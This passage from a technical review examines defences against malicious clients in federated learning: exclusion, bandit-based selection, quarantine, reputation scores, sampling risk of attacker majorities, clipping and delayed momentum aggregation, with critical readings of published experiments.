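Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Spambase, a collection of emails. They divided the data equally among 10 or 100 clients, 30% of them bad, and every client took part in every round until the server blocked it. The bad clients either added large random numbers to the model, changed all their labels to zero, or trained honestly on very noisy data. The table gives the percentage of bad clients that the server blocked, with the average number of rounds it took to block them in brackets.

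| Dataset | Clients | Random updates | Label flipping | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.7) | 100% (5.0) |
| MNIST | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (9.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (6.6) | 100% (5.0) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (7.6) |
| Spambase | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.1) | 100% (7.4) |
| Spambase | 100 | 100% (5.2) | 100% (5.8) | 100% (5.6) |
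| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% (5.0) | 90% (8.0) | 20% (32.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.1) | 2.7% (84.1) |

The server missed most of the noisy clients on CIFAR-10, but accuracy hardly fell. With ten clients, the error was 31.6% when some were noisy and 31.9% when none were. With 100 clients, it was 35.7% in both cases. Plain averaging also lost almost no accuracy, so the noisy clients' updates were not harmful enough to need blocking.

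Against label flipping with ten clients on MNIST, the method's error was 3.0%, compared with 8.5% for plain averaging, 11.6% for the median and 79.0% for Multi-Krum. The lower error is due to the filter, since every client took part in each round and blocking a client whose updates the server already discards does not change the average.

Muñoz-González and colleagues report that blocking reduces traffic by 28.5% when clients send random updates. This matches the traffic formula for 30% of clients blocked after 5 of 100 rounds. Blocking them after six rounds would save 28.2%.

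The server also needed little computation. In a test with 100 clients on MNIST, it took 0.35 seconds per round, compared with 4.51 seconds for Multi-Krum, 3.68 for the median and 0.03 for plain averaging. All 100 clients were honest, so the time saved over Multi-Krum and the median comes from the filter, which compares each client with one average, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of clients. Blocking attackers would reduce the time further.

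All three kinds of bad client were fairly crude. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks might get through, and they did not test the variance attack or backdoors.

### MAB-RFL: selection as a bandit problem

When the server selects only some of the clients, its choice also determines which clients it can learn about. If it always picks the clients with the best records (exploitation), it may never discover that a client with a poor record has become useful, but if it keeps trying clients it is unsure about (exploration), it wastes places on attackers. All bandit problems involve this trade-off. Wan and colleagues base their method, MAB-RFL, on Thompson sampling, a standard solution that draws a random value for each option from a distribution of its likely quality, then picks the option with the highest value.

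MAB-RFL selects many clients per round, so it changes the last step. For each client $k$, the server keeps a count $B_k$ of good verdicts and a count $M_k$ of bad ones, both starting at 1. Before each round it draws

$$p_k \sim \text{Beta}(B_k, M_k)$$

and selects the client with probability $p_k$. If this leaves no clients at all, the server picks a random group.

Wan and colleagues explain that a client with few verdicts has a widely spread distribution, so it sometimes gets a high $p_k$ and another chance. This is how exploration works in Thompson sampling, where a single high draw can win the round. In MAB-RFL, however, the spread makes no difference to how often the server selects a client. Averaged over all possible draws, the chance of selection is simply

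$$\frac{B_k}{B_k+M_k}$$

A client with one count of each kind and a client with fifty of each both have a 50% chance of being selected. MAB-RFL explores only because this chance never reaches zero.

The fraction also shows how quickly attackers disappear if every verdict is correct. After $m$ bad verdicts, an attacked client has a chance of $1/(m+2)$, so it waits $m+2$ rounds on average for its next selection. Its $n$th selection therefore comes, on average, after

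$$2 + 3 + \dots + (n+1) = \frac{n(n+3)}{2}$$

rounds. This is 90 rounds for the 12th selection and 104 for the 13th. In 100 rounds, the server selects an attacked client about 12 or 13 times, compared with 50 times if the chance stayed at one half.

Under MAB-RFL, an honest client misses only about five of the 100 rounds, so the number of clients per round is not fixed. With 50 clients, 15 of them attacked, it starts at about 25 and rises to about 36. Over 100 rounds, this adds up to roughly 3,500 local training runs, compared with 5,000 under full participation and 2,500 if every client always had a one-half chance of being selected. MAB-RFL thus uses its verdicts partly to bring in more honest clients. An operator that can handle only ten clients per round would have to change the rule.

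### How MAB-RFL reaches its verdicts

MAB-RFL uses two filters. One looks for sybil attacks, in which attacked clients send identical or nearly identical updates, as they do in the variance attack. Krum favours such updates because they lie close together. Wan and colleagues treat similarity as suspicious instead. They found that the highest cosine similarity between any two honest updates fell to about zero after several rounds, even with IID data. (The filter in adaptive federated averaging compares whole models, which stay similar because they all start the round from the same parameters.)

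The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is at least

$$\max\left(c_{\max}\, e^{(1-t)/20},\; c_{\min}\right)$$

where $t$ is the round. On CIFAR-10, this limit falls from 0.3 in the first round to 0.1 by round 23. The server then gives a bad verdict to every client in the largest linked group.

The other filter deals with attackers whose updates differ from one another. It uses a form of momentum in which a client's earlier updates fade with every round, including those the client sits out:

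$$m_t^k = g_t^k + \lambda^{\,t-t_k}\, m_{t_k}^k$$

Here $t_k$ is the last round in which the client took part. The server scales the results to equal length, reduces them to a few main features and divides the clients into two clusters. It marks the smaller cluster as bad unless the two clusters point in similar enough directions.

The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$, so an update from two rounds earlier has a hundredth of the weight of the new one. Each verdict therefore depends almost entirely on the current round, and the method keeps its long-term history in the counts $B_k$ and $M_k$.

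### Accuracy under attack

Wan and colleagues trained models with 50 clients for 100 rounds on non-IID data. They tested label flipping, the variance attack, and an attack optimised against Krum. In the optimised attack, half of the attacked clients sent the harmful update and the other half copied an honest client's. The copies formed the largest group, so the sybil filter removed them along with the honest client they copied, but it missed the harmful updates.

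They compared MAB-RFL with five other rules, four of which are in the table. One of the five, DnC, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates that lie furthest along it. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and attack | Attackers | Krum | Median | Centred clipping | DnC | MAB-RFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 0% | 63.4 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
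| CIFAR-10, optimised | 30% | 10.0 | 48.5 | 10.0 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10, variance | 30% | 38.8 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, label flipping | 30% | 47.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised | 48% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10, variance | 48% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 40.6 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, label flipping | 48% | 26.8 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 73.8 |
| MNIST, optimised | 48% | 9.9 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
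| MNIST, variance | 48% | 10.0 | 33.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 96.9 |
| MNIST, label flipping | 48% | 3.7 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 77.9 | 95.3 |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 77.0% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on MNIST, and MAB-RFL scored less than one percentage point lower. With 30% attackers, DnC did about as well as MAB-RFL against two of the three attacks. The gap between DnC and MAB-RFL became large when nearly half of the clients were attackers.

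In Wan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the optimised attack reduced MAB-RFL's accuracy from 76.3% to 67.4% when 40% of clients were attackers, although they write that none of the attacks affected it.

The comparison doesn't show how much of MAB-RFL's advantage comes from selection, because MAB-RFL also uses different filters from its rivals, and Wan and colleagues did not test those filters with random selection. Only their small 50-client sampling experiment isolates the choice of clients, and it assumes perfect verdicts.

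### Permanent blocks, falling chances and quarantine

A server can also exclude clients for limited periods. *MONZA* (Veiga, Morais and colleagues, 2026) quarantines a client for $2^n$ rounds after its $n$th bad verdict, then makes it eligible again. A client that always attacks and is always detected takes part in only six of the first 132 rounds: 1, 4, 9, 18, 35 and 68.

With perfect verdicts, the number of times an attacked client takes part is:

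| Rule | In 100 rounds | In 1,000 rounds | Can the client return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant one-half chance | 50 | 500 | Never excluded |
| Falling chance (MAB-RFL) | 12–13 | 43 | Yes, in any round |
| Doubling quarantine (MONZA) | 6 | 9 | Yes, after a fixed wait |
| Permanent block (adaptive federated averaging) | 6 | 6 | No |

A permanent block stops the waste soonest, but quarantine is almost as fast. Lowering a client's chance of selection after each bad verdict is slower, because each verdict reduces the chance less than the one before. The first bad verdict lowers it from 50% to 33%, while the eleventh lowers it from 8.3% to 7.7%.

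Soft exclusion is useful when a fault is temporary. Suppose a client receives six bad verdicts because of a broken sensor, which its owner then repairs. Adaptive federated averaging has already blocked the client permanently, so the server never sees another update from it that could correct the decision. Under MAB-RFL, the client still has a one-in-eight chance of selection. On average, it waits eight rounds for its next turn and needs about 23 rounds in total to get back to an even chance.

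In Veiga and colleagues' experiments, 30 of 100 clients were malicious and could switch between four crude attacks from round to round. On non-IID data, MONZA reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for zPROBE, an earlier method, and 55% for plain averaging without attackers. MONZA also took 66% less time than zPROBE. Since the two methods detect attackers differently, we cannot credit these gains to quarantine alone.

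### What happens when verdicts are unreliable

Hard and soft exclusion respond differently to a mediocre filter. Under MAB-RFL, which uses soft exclusion, a client's chance of selection settles at the share of its verdicts that are good. If the filter catches an attacker 60% of the time, the server still selects that attacker in about 40% of rounds. Adaptive federated averaging, which uses hard exclusion, eventually blocks the same attacker completely, but if the filter catches it only 40% of the time, the attacker will probably remain until the end of training. Even a small majority of bad verdicts thus leads to a permanent block, which helps only if the majority is right.

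Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, examined this dependence directly. They measured how often seven defences rejected malicious and honest clients in a federation of 20, six of them malicious. They then simulated the reputation scores that verdicts with those error rates would produce. These are two of the results for a backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST with non-IID data:

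| Defence | Malicious clients rejected | Honest clients rejected | Final reputation, malicious | Final reputation, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 26% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| AutoDFL | 49% | 29% | 0.42 | 0.77 |

AutoDFL ranks clients by how much their updates improve accuracy. This does little to help detect a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so malicious clients kept a fairly good reputation. Bouchiha and Blanc found that their reputation model followed the filter's error rates without improving them. They intend reputation to guide client selection, but tested only the filtering and the scores.

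A filter that always rejects a fixed number of clients is a particularly poor source of verdicts. In these tests, Multi-Krum kept 13 of the 20 updates although 14 clients were honest, so it had to reject at least one honest client in every round. It rejected 7% of honest clients, or one in 14, when the attack began in the first round, and 26% when the attack began in round 60. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that the attackers had more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum also had to reject seven clients in every round before the attack, when all of them were honest. Such rejections are misleading if the server counts them as evidence, though they are harmless if they only affect one average.

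### FLARE and selection by reputation

Newer methods often replace the count of verdicts with a reputation score that combines several kinds of evidence. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the broadest tests, covering six attacks and seven rival methods. The tests used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each of 200 rounds, and each experiment was repeated five times.

FLARE scores a client on whether its updates keep pointing in a similar direction, how far they lie from the round's average, and how regularly it takes part and responds. The server combines these scores into a reputation between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. Good behaviour adds 0.05 and suspicious behaviour subtracts 0.15, so a client needs three good rounds to make up for a bad one.

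The server compares each client's reputation with a threshold $\Theta$, which starts at 0.5 and changes during training. A client at or above $\Theta$ counts as trusted. A client between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$ counts as suspicious and has less influence on the average. The server leaves out clients below $\Theta/2$. At the starting threshold, two suspicious rounds lower a new client's reputation from 0.5 to 0.2 and exclude it.

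Younesi and colleagues say that clients with a higher reputation are more likely to be selected, but in their experiments the server chose at random among all clients above the threshold, which is closer to hard exclusion. They also say that temporarily unreliable clients can recover. However, their published algorithm subtracts another 0.15 in every round from the reputation of any client below $\Theta/2$, even if the server has not selected it. Unless the threshold falls far enough, that client's reputation drops to zero and stays there.

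With random noise attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE's accuracy fell from 92.2% with 5% attackers to 85.1% with 30%. Younesi and colleagues also removed one component at a time to see how much it contributed. The largest loss came from removing what they call soft exclusion, which here means giving suspicious clients a lower weight instead of accepting or rejecting them outright:

| Attackers | Full FLARE (%) | Without soft exclusion (%) | Difference |
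|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.2 | 83.5 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 82.4 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 88.6 | 79.9 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 85.1 | 76.7 | 8.4 |

The difference hardly changes with the number of attackers, though it should grow if soft exclusion mainly helped against them. Soft exclusion more likely helps by preserving the contributions of honest clients with unusual data, whom a strict filter would reject. The experiment has no version with random selection, so it cannot show what selecting by reputation adds.

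FLARE failed against the variance attack on harder datasets. Its accuracy was 86.3% on MNIST but only 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This may be partly because only ten of 100 clients participate in each round. Over 200 rounds, the server receives only about 20 updates from each client, which provide little evidence of a small, steady shift.

Younesi and colleagues also report F1-scores, which combine the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct. These scores are hard to interpret because they may measure how well the model classifies images rather than how well the server detects attackers. The score on MNIST is 0.958 even without an attack, when there are no attackers to catch, and under the variance attack the scores have the same digits as the accuracies on all three datasets (0.863, 0.293 and 0.226).

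### Other ways to use a record

Exclusion can also have several stages. *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026) proposes full admission for trusted clients, limited participation for those on probation, and suspension for repeat offenders. Suspended clients can later re-enter with a temporary cap on their trust score. If there are more eligible clients than places, the coordinator admits those with the highest trust first.

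Selecting by several criteria at once can weaken the effect of reputation. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) ranks clients by hardware (weight 0.4), spare capacity (0.2), network speed (0.1) and reputation (0.3), so that unreliable clients are less likely to be selected and send a bad update. But an attacker with a reputation of zero can still score 0.7 if its hardware, spare capacity and network speed are all perfect. A client with a perfect reputation and the same spare capacity and network speed scores lower than this attacker if its hardware rating is below 0.25.

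*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026) starts each client's trust at 0.60 and lowers it by about 2% in every round the client sits out. If the server selected ten of 100 clients at random, a typical client would lose about 16% of its trust between selections without doing anything wrong. This works against exploration, because the clients the server knows least about come to look less trustworthy.

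*VARS-FL* (2026), whose bandit method assumes honest clients, notes that old records also become outdated because a client's usefulness changes as the model trains. The server should therefore give more weight to recent rounds. MAB-RFL and adaptive federated averaging give verdicts from all rounds equal weight.

### When the server can judge only groups

All of these methods require a verdict on each client, which the server cannot reach if secure aggregation hides the individual updates. FPP, the rollback system of Assumpcao and Villas, therefore judges whole rounds. It multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in a bad round by 0.85. After a good round, it multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum reputation of 1. One good round is enough to undo the penalty from one bad round, so an honest client that trained alongside an attacker soon recovers.

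Reputation affects only the choice of the nine evaluators from the 12 clients. At first, each client has a 75% chance of being chosen. If an attacker has a reputation of 0.05 and all the others have 1, its chance falls to about 7%. The evaluators with the highest losses get the training places, so an attacker chosen as an evaluator can get one by reporting a high loss.

In *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, Gouge (2025) uses verdicts on groups to permanently remove individual clients. Intermediate servers average the updates of small groups, and the main server receives only these averages. It shuffles the clients into new groups every round. Each client gains a point when its group looks malicious and loses one when it looks clean, and the server removes any client that reaches a set score. Attackers should gain points faster than honest clients because they corrupt the average of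 every group they join, while an honest client should share a group with an attacker only some of the time.

Gouge sets the limit so that an honest client has less than a 1% chance of landing in a malicious group that many times in a row. If a fraction $p$ of the groups contain an attacker, the limit is

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

With 100 clients in pairs and 30 attackers, at most 30 of the 50 pairs contain an attacker, which gives $p = 0.6$ and a limit of ten rounds. This is more cautious than necessary, because even then only 30 of the 70 honest clients have an attacker as their partner. Using their actual risk of 43% would reduce the limit to six. With groups of four, 30 attackers could be spread across all 25 groups. The formula then has $p = 1$ and gives no limit, because the server could no longer tell attackers from honest clients by the groups they were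 in.

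## How often does random selection let attackers outnumber honest clients?

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean tolerate a limited share of Byzantine clients among those selected for a round. With ten updates, Krum tolerates at most three Byzantine ones, however many clients the federation has. A server that selects ten clients at random from a federation in which 30% are malicious gets three malicious clients on average, but four in some rounds and six or more in a few.

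Six attackers among ten clients can set the median of every parameter to any value they like. Even five can make the median huge by all sending the same huge number, because the median of ten values is usually the average of the middle two, and one of those would be theirs. A filter that accepts the larger group of similar updates may also keep the attackers' updates and discard the honest ones.

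### Ten clients out of 50

If $b$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server selects $n$ at random, the number $X$ of malicious clients in the round follows a hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr(X=k) = \frac{\binom{b}{k}\binom{N-b}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ malicious clients and $n-k$ honest ones, and the denominator counts all possible selections. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) used this distribution to model backdoor attackers under random selection.

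With 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and ten places, there are about 10.27 billion possible selections. About 262 million of them contain exactly six malicious clients, which is 2.6%. The full distribution is:

| Malicious clients among the ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds (%) | 1.8 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 29.8 | 21.6 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

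Attackers fill at least half of the places in 12.5% of rounds and have a strict majority in 3.0%. A 3% risk adds up over a training run. The chance of at least one majority round in 100 is

$$1-(1-0.030)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The selected attackers exceed Krum's limit in 34% of rounds, far more often than they form a majority, because the limit is lower than a majority. If all 50 clients took part, Krum could tolerate up to 23 attackers, so the same 15 would never exceed the limit.

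The risk depends heavily on how many attackers the aggregation rule can tolerate. Plain averaging tolerates none, and *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calculates that about 68% of rounds include at least one attacker when five of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 20. A defence that tolerates 40% malicious clients can handle 12 in a round of 30, so exceeding its limit takes at least 13. If 10% of all clients are malicious, the chance of that happening in 25,000 rounds is about 6%, by the binomial approximation used in *FedVal* (2023). *FedVal* concludes that the limit will very likely be exceeded at some point in those rounds, but it counts every round with nine or more malicious clients, and nine is only 30% of the round.

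### What changes when the server excludes attackers

Suppose the server has excluded some of the 15 attackers and still selects ten clients per round from those that remain:

| Attackers excluded | Clients left | Rounds with 4 or more attackers | Rounds with 5 or more | Rounds with 6 or more | Chance of 6 or more at least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 34.1% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 95% |
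| 5 | 45 | 13.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 31% |
| 10 | 40 | 1.0% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |

The server can prevent an attacker majority without finding every attacker. If it excludes ten of the 15, the remaining five cannot fill more than half of the ten places, and the share of rounds beyond Krum's limit falls from about a third to 1%.

Because random selection can give attackers a majority, the operator has a reason to exclude them even without needing to save traffic or reduce the noise that wasted places cause. A perfect filter would make exclusion unnecessary, but filters that compare updates with one another are least reliable when attackers are in the majority, which is when filtering matters most.

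The exclusions also have to come early, because the chance of at least one round with an attacker majority is already 26% in the first ten rounds. It reaches 53% by round 25, when this server has received about five updates from each client.

### How many clients the server has to select

A server can also reduce the risk by selecting more clients, because the share of attackers in a large random sample tends to be closer to their share of all clients. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients are enough for federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. The rule tolerates up to $f$ Byzantine clients among the $n$ selected in a round, so the guarantee holds only if the server selects at most $f$ Byzantine clients in each of the $T$ rounds.

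Let $\beta=b/N$ be the share of Byzantine clients in the federation. The chance of selecting more than $f$ in one round is at most $e^{-nD}$, where

$$D(a,\beta) = a\ln\frac{a}{\beta} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-\beta}, \qquad a=\frac{f}{n}$$

$D$ measures how unusual a sample with share $a$ is when the true share is $\beta$. The chance of exceeding the limit at least once in $T$ rounds is then at most $Te^{-nD}$. To stay within the limit throughout training with probability $q$, the server can therefore select

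$$n \ge \frac{\ln\bigl(T/(1-q)\bigr)}{D(f/n,\beta)}$$

A rule can tolerate at most just under half of the round, which leads to a minimum sample size of

$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-q)\bigr)}{D(1/2,\beta)} \right\rceil + 2$$

With 10% Byzantine clients, 500 rounds and $q=0.99$, the minimum is 26 clients. Tripling the number of rounds raises it only to 29, because $T$ appears inside a logarithm. Allouah and colleagues also prove that if the server selects fewer clients than the minimum by more than a constant factor, the chance of breaking the limit exceeds $1-q$.

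Selecting more than the minimum improves the final model, up to a point. Byzantine clients cause an error that does not disappear with longer training, and with a good aggregation rule it is of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a client's gradients, $K$ is the number of local steps and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the clients' data differ. A small round has to allow for unlucky draws. With 26 clients, Allouah and colleagues set $f$ to 11, or 42% of the round, although only 10% of the federation is Byzantine. In a larger round, the server can choose a limit closer to the true share. Once $f/n$ is within a constant factor of $\beta$, the error has reached the lowest order possible for this kind of method, and further clients cannot improve it by more than a constant factor.

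Their formulas give these sample sizes for 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success:

| Byzantine share | Clients needed for the guarantee | Clients after which the order of the error stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

If a threshold exceeds the number of clients in the federation, the server selects all of them. The second threshold is higher when 10% of clients are Byzantine than when 20% are, because the target error is proportional to the Byzantine share and is therefore stricter at 10%.

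The size of the federation does not otherwise affect these numbers. If a phone system selects 300 clients per round from a population of millions, the chance that a given round has a malicious majority is below one in a hundred billion, even if 30% of the population is malicious. Majority rounds are mainly a danger when each round selects few clients.

In small federations, the formula overestimates how many clients the server must select. For 50 clients, 15 attackers and 100 rounds, it gives 124, so the server would have to select all 50. The exact hypergeometric calculation shows that 29 are enough for a 99% chance that honest clients outnumber attackers in every round. After the server has excluded ten attackers, selecting 11 of the remaining 40 clients guarantees an honest majority, with 62% less traffic per round than selecting 29.

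Allouah and colleagues also looked for a threshold experimentally. They trained a model on FEMNIST with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, and found that training failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients per round. However, their simulation set every model parameter to zero whenever the number of selected attackers exceeded the limit. The experiment therefore tests whether attackers get the opportunity to take over, not how much damage a real attack would do.

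### When clients come and go

In some systems, the server cannot control how many clients take part in each round, because connections fail or satellites move out of range. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) analyses this case. It uses the term "dynamic participation exposure" for a round in which the participating clients violate, or nearly violate, the aggregation rule's conditions. In the calculations, a round meets this definition when the Byzantine share of its clients reaches a threshold $\tau$.

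Each client takes part independently with probability $p$, so the number of clients in a round is random. Given that number, the number of attackers is hypergeometric, as before. If $P$ is the chance of exposure in one round, the chance of at least one exposed round in $W$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$, which approaches 1 as training continues.

In the paper's main example, 30 of 200 clients are Byzantine and $\tau=0.33$. When each client takes part in 2% of rounds, a round has four clients on average, and just over 21% of rounds are exposed. After 20 rounds, the chance of at least one exposure is 99%. The 99% figure assumes independent rounds, which may not hold for satellites, because the same ones tend to be in range together.

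Lower participation can also reduce exposure. If clients take part so rarely that almost every round has just one, the Byzantine share is either 0 or 100%, and the chance of exposure falls to 15%, the share of attackers in the federation. Small rounds also make the result very sensitive to the threshold. One attacker among three clients is 33.3%, which counts as exposure at $\tau=0.33$ but not at 0.34, so raising $\tau$ to 0.34 would reduce the 21% to about 12%.

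An exposed round does not necessarily ruin the model. Maric and Abbas simulated 300 rounds in which attackers flipped the signs of their updates and the server took the median of all updates. With 30% participation, the squared error in the parameters fell below 0.001. With 3% participation, about 21% of rounds were exposed, and the model still improved, but its error levelled off at around 0.01. Some of that error may be ordinary noise, because the average round had six clients, compared with 60 at 30% participation.

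The simplest remedy tested was to skip any round with fewer than eight clients. This removed the spikes in the error but slowed training, since about three quarters of rounds are that small at 3% participation. Storing updates until eight had arrived worked better, and early progress was about as fast as with no minimum. Neither remedy prevents exposure altogether, because attackers still reach the 0.33 threshold in about 10% of random groups of eight clients.

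Attackers may also choose when to take part. If they make up 15% of the federation but join twice as often as honest clients, they will make up about 26% of the average round. They could also wait for small rounds, where a few attackers can form a majority.

### Clipping gradient differences

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, propose a method that limits the damage even if every client in a round is Byzantine. The server keeps an estimate $g$ of the gradient and lets each round change it only slightly:

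1. The server moves the model $x$ a small step against the current estimate.
2. Each selected client computes how much its gradient has changed between the old model and the new one, and sends this difference $\Delta_i$.
3. The server shortens (clips) any difference longer than a limit $\lambda$, combines the results with a robust rule and adds the outcome to $g$.
4. Occasionally, a larger group of clients sends complete gradients instead, and the server uses them to replace the estimate.

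In an ordinary round, the new estimate is

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \text{Agg}\bigl(\{\text{clip}_{\lambda}(\Delta_i)\}\bigr), \qquad \lambda = 2L\,\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert$$

The limit relies on the loss being smooth, meaning that an honest gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. Suppose the model has one parameter, $L=2$ and the last step was 0.1. An honest client's gradient changed by at most 0.2, and the server clips at 0.4. If all ten clients in the round are attackers and send −1,000, the median of the clipped values is −0.4. This lowers an estimate of 1.0 to 0.6, so the next step is shorter but in the same direction. As training settles, the steps shrink, so attackers can change the estimate by less.

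Errors from bad rounds stay in the estimate until the server replaces it with one computed from complete gradients. These gradients are not clipped, so the larger group of clients that sends them must always include enough honest ones. With 15 attackers and a rule that tolerates 45% attackers, that group needs at least 34 clients. The method therefore still needs occasional large rounds.

Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method converges if fewer than half of all clients are Byzantine, the loss is smooth and honest clients' gradients differ by a bounded amount. The proof requires smaller steps when bad rounds are more frequent. The remaining error goes to zero with IID data and is of order $\zeta^2/\rho$ with non-IID data, where $\rho$ is the chance of a round with complete gradients. Allouah and colleagues object that $\rho$ has to be small to limit computation, so the error can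 become very large when clients have many examples.

Malinovsky and colleagues designed an attack in which Byzantine clients behave honestly unless they outnumber the honest clients in a round. When they do, they try to push the model back to its starting point. In one test, 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, trained a simple classifier on identical data, and the server selected four per round. By the hypergeometric formula, attackers have a majority in 3.2% of such rounds. The model stayed at its starting point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it. Training with clipping also took less total computation than using all 20 clients in every round.

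A server that excludes clients based on a filter's verdicts may also never collect enough evidence to exclude these attackers. In about 97% of rounds, they send nothing that a filter could detect, and in the rest they are the majority, so many filters would compare the honest clients against them. Clipping limits the damage without having to identify anyone.

The proof does not cover the version that Malinovsky and colleagues recommend for neural networks, which clips differences in momentum instead of gradients. They tested this version on non-IID MNIST data, again with five Byzantine clients among 20. No aggregation rule withstood the push-back attack without clipping. Under the other attacks, including the variance attack and label flipping, each rule did at least as well with clipping as without it.

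### Delayed momentum aggregation

With clipping, attackers can still outnumber honest clients in some rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) avoids this by having the server aggregate over all clients in every round, including those it did not select. The server stores each client's momentum, a running average of its gradients. In each round, it receives new momentum from the selected clients and reuses the stored momentum of the rest. With 50 clients, 15 of them attackers, the malicious share of the aggregated vectors is always 30%, even if all ten selected clients are malicious.

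Stored momentum becomes outdated, so the server reduces its weight each round. If it selects each client with probability $p$, the momentum of client $i$ in their algorithm, DeMoA, is

$$m_i^t = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\, g_i^t & \text{if the server selects the client}\\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

where $g_i^t$ is the client's new gradient and $\alpha$ sets how much weight it gets. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $p=0.2$, old momentum loses 10% of its weight in every round, and a new gradient enters with a weight of 0.5. Averaged over the random selection, this is ordinary momentum, with 90% of the old value and 10% of the new gradient. A simpler design would leave an absent client's momentum unchanged. It has the same average, but Otsuka and colleagues show that it adds variance, because the weight of the old momentum then depends on whether the server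 happened to select the client.

DeMoA adds no traffic, but the server must store momentum for every client. For a network with 4.9 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, this takes about 1 GB for 50 clients and 20 TB for a million. The method also needs clients to take part repeatedly. If a phone takes part only once, its stored momentum soon becomes outdated as the model changes.

Otsuka and colleagues prove convergence when the loss is smooth, the gradient noise is bounded and the clients' data differ by a limited amount. The remaining error is of order $c\delta\zeta^2$, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share and $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. Unlike the error of the clipping method, it does not grow when the server selects fewer clients. However, the proof requires

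$$\delta < \min\left(\frac{1}{2},\; \frac{1}{60c\,\bigl(B^2+\alpha(1-p)\bigr)}\right)$$

where $B$ measures how far differences between clients grow with the gradient. Otsuka and colleagues call this condition mild because it does not tighten without limit as $p$ falls. But in their own example, with $c=10$, $B=0$ and $\alpha=1$, a participation rate of 10% allows a Byzantine share of only about 0.2%. A smaller $\alpha$ loosens the condition.

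The experiments far exceeded that limit, with five Byzantine clients out of 25. On CIFAR-10, each client had a 10% chance of taking part in each round, so attackers outnumbered honest clients in about 7% of rounds. With centred clipping as the aggregation rule, DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings across five attacks, including the variance attack. The momentum version of the gradient-difference method was less accurate, and on non-IID data it was unstable and sometimes failed. Otsuka and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to clipping, which also distorts honest updates.

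The comparison with methods that use only the current round's updates is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10, a majority round occurred in the first epoch, and Otsuka and colleagues report that these methods collapsed. On MNIST, the main graphs show these methods only up to the first majority round, so it is unclear whether they could have recovered.

DeMoA also performed poorly with some other aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues have not yet tested attacks designed to exploit the stored momentum. Such attacks seem possible, because a malicious update still counts while its sender is absent. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $p=0.1$, its weight takes about seven rounds to halve. Like clipping, DeMoA leaves the attackers in the federation.

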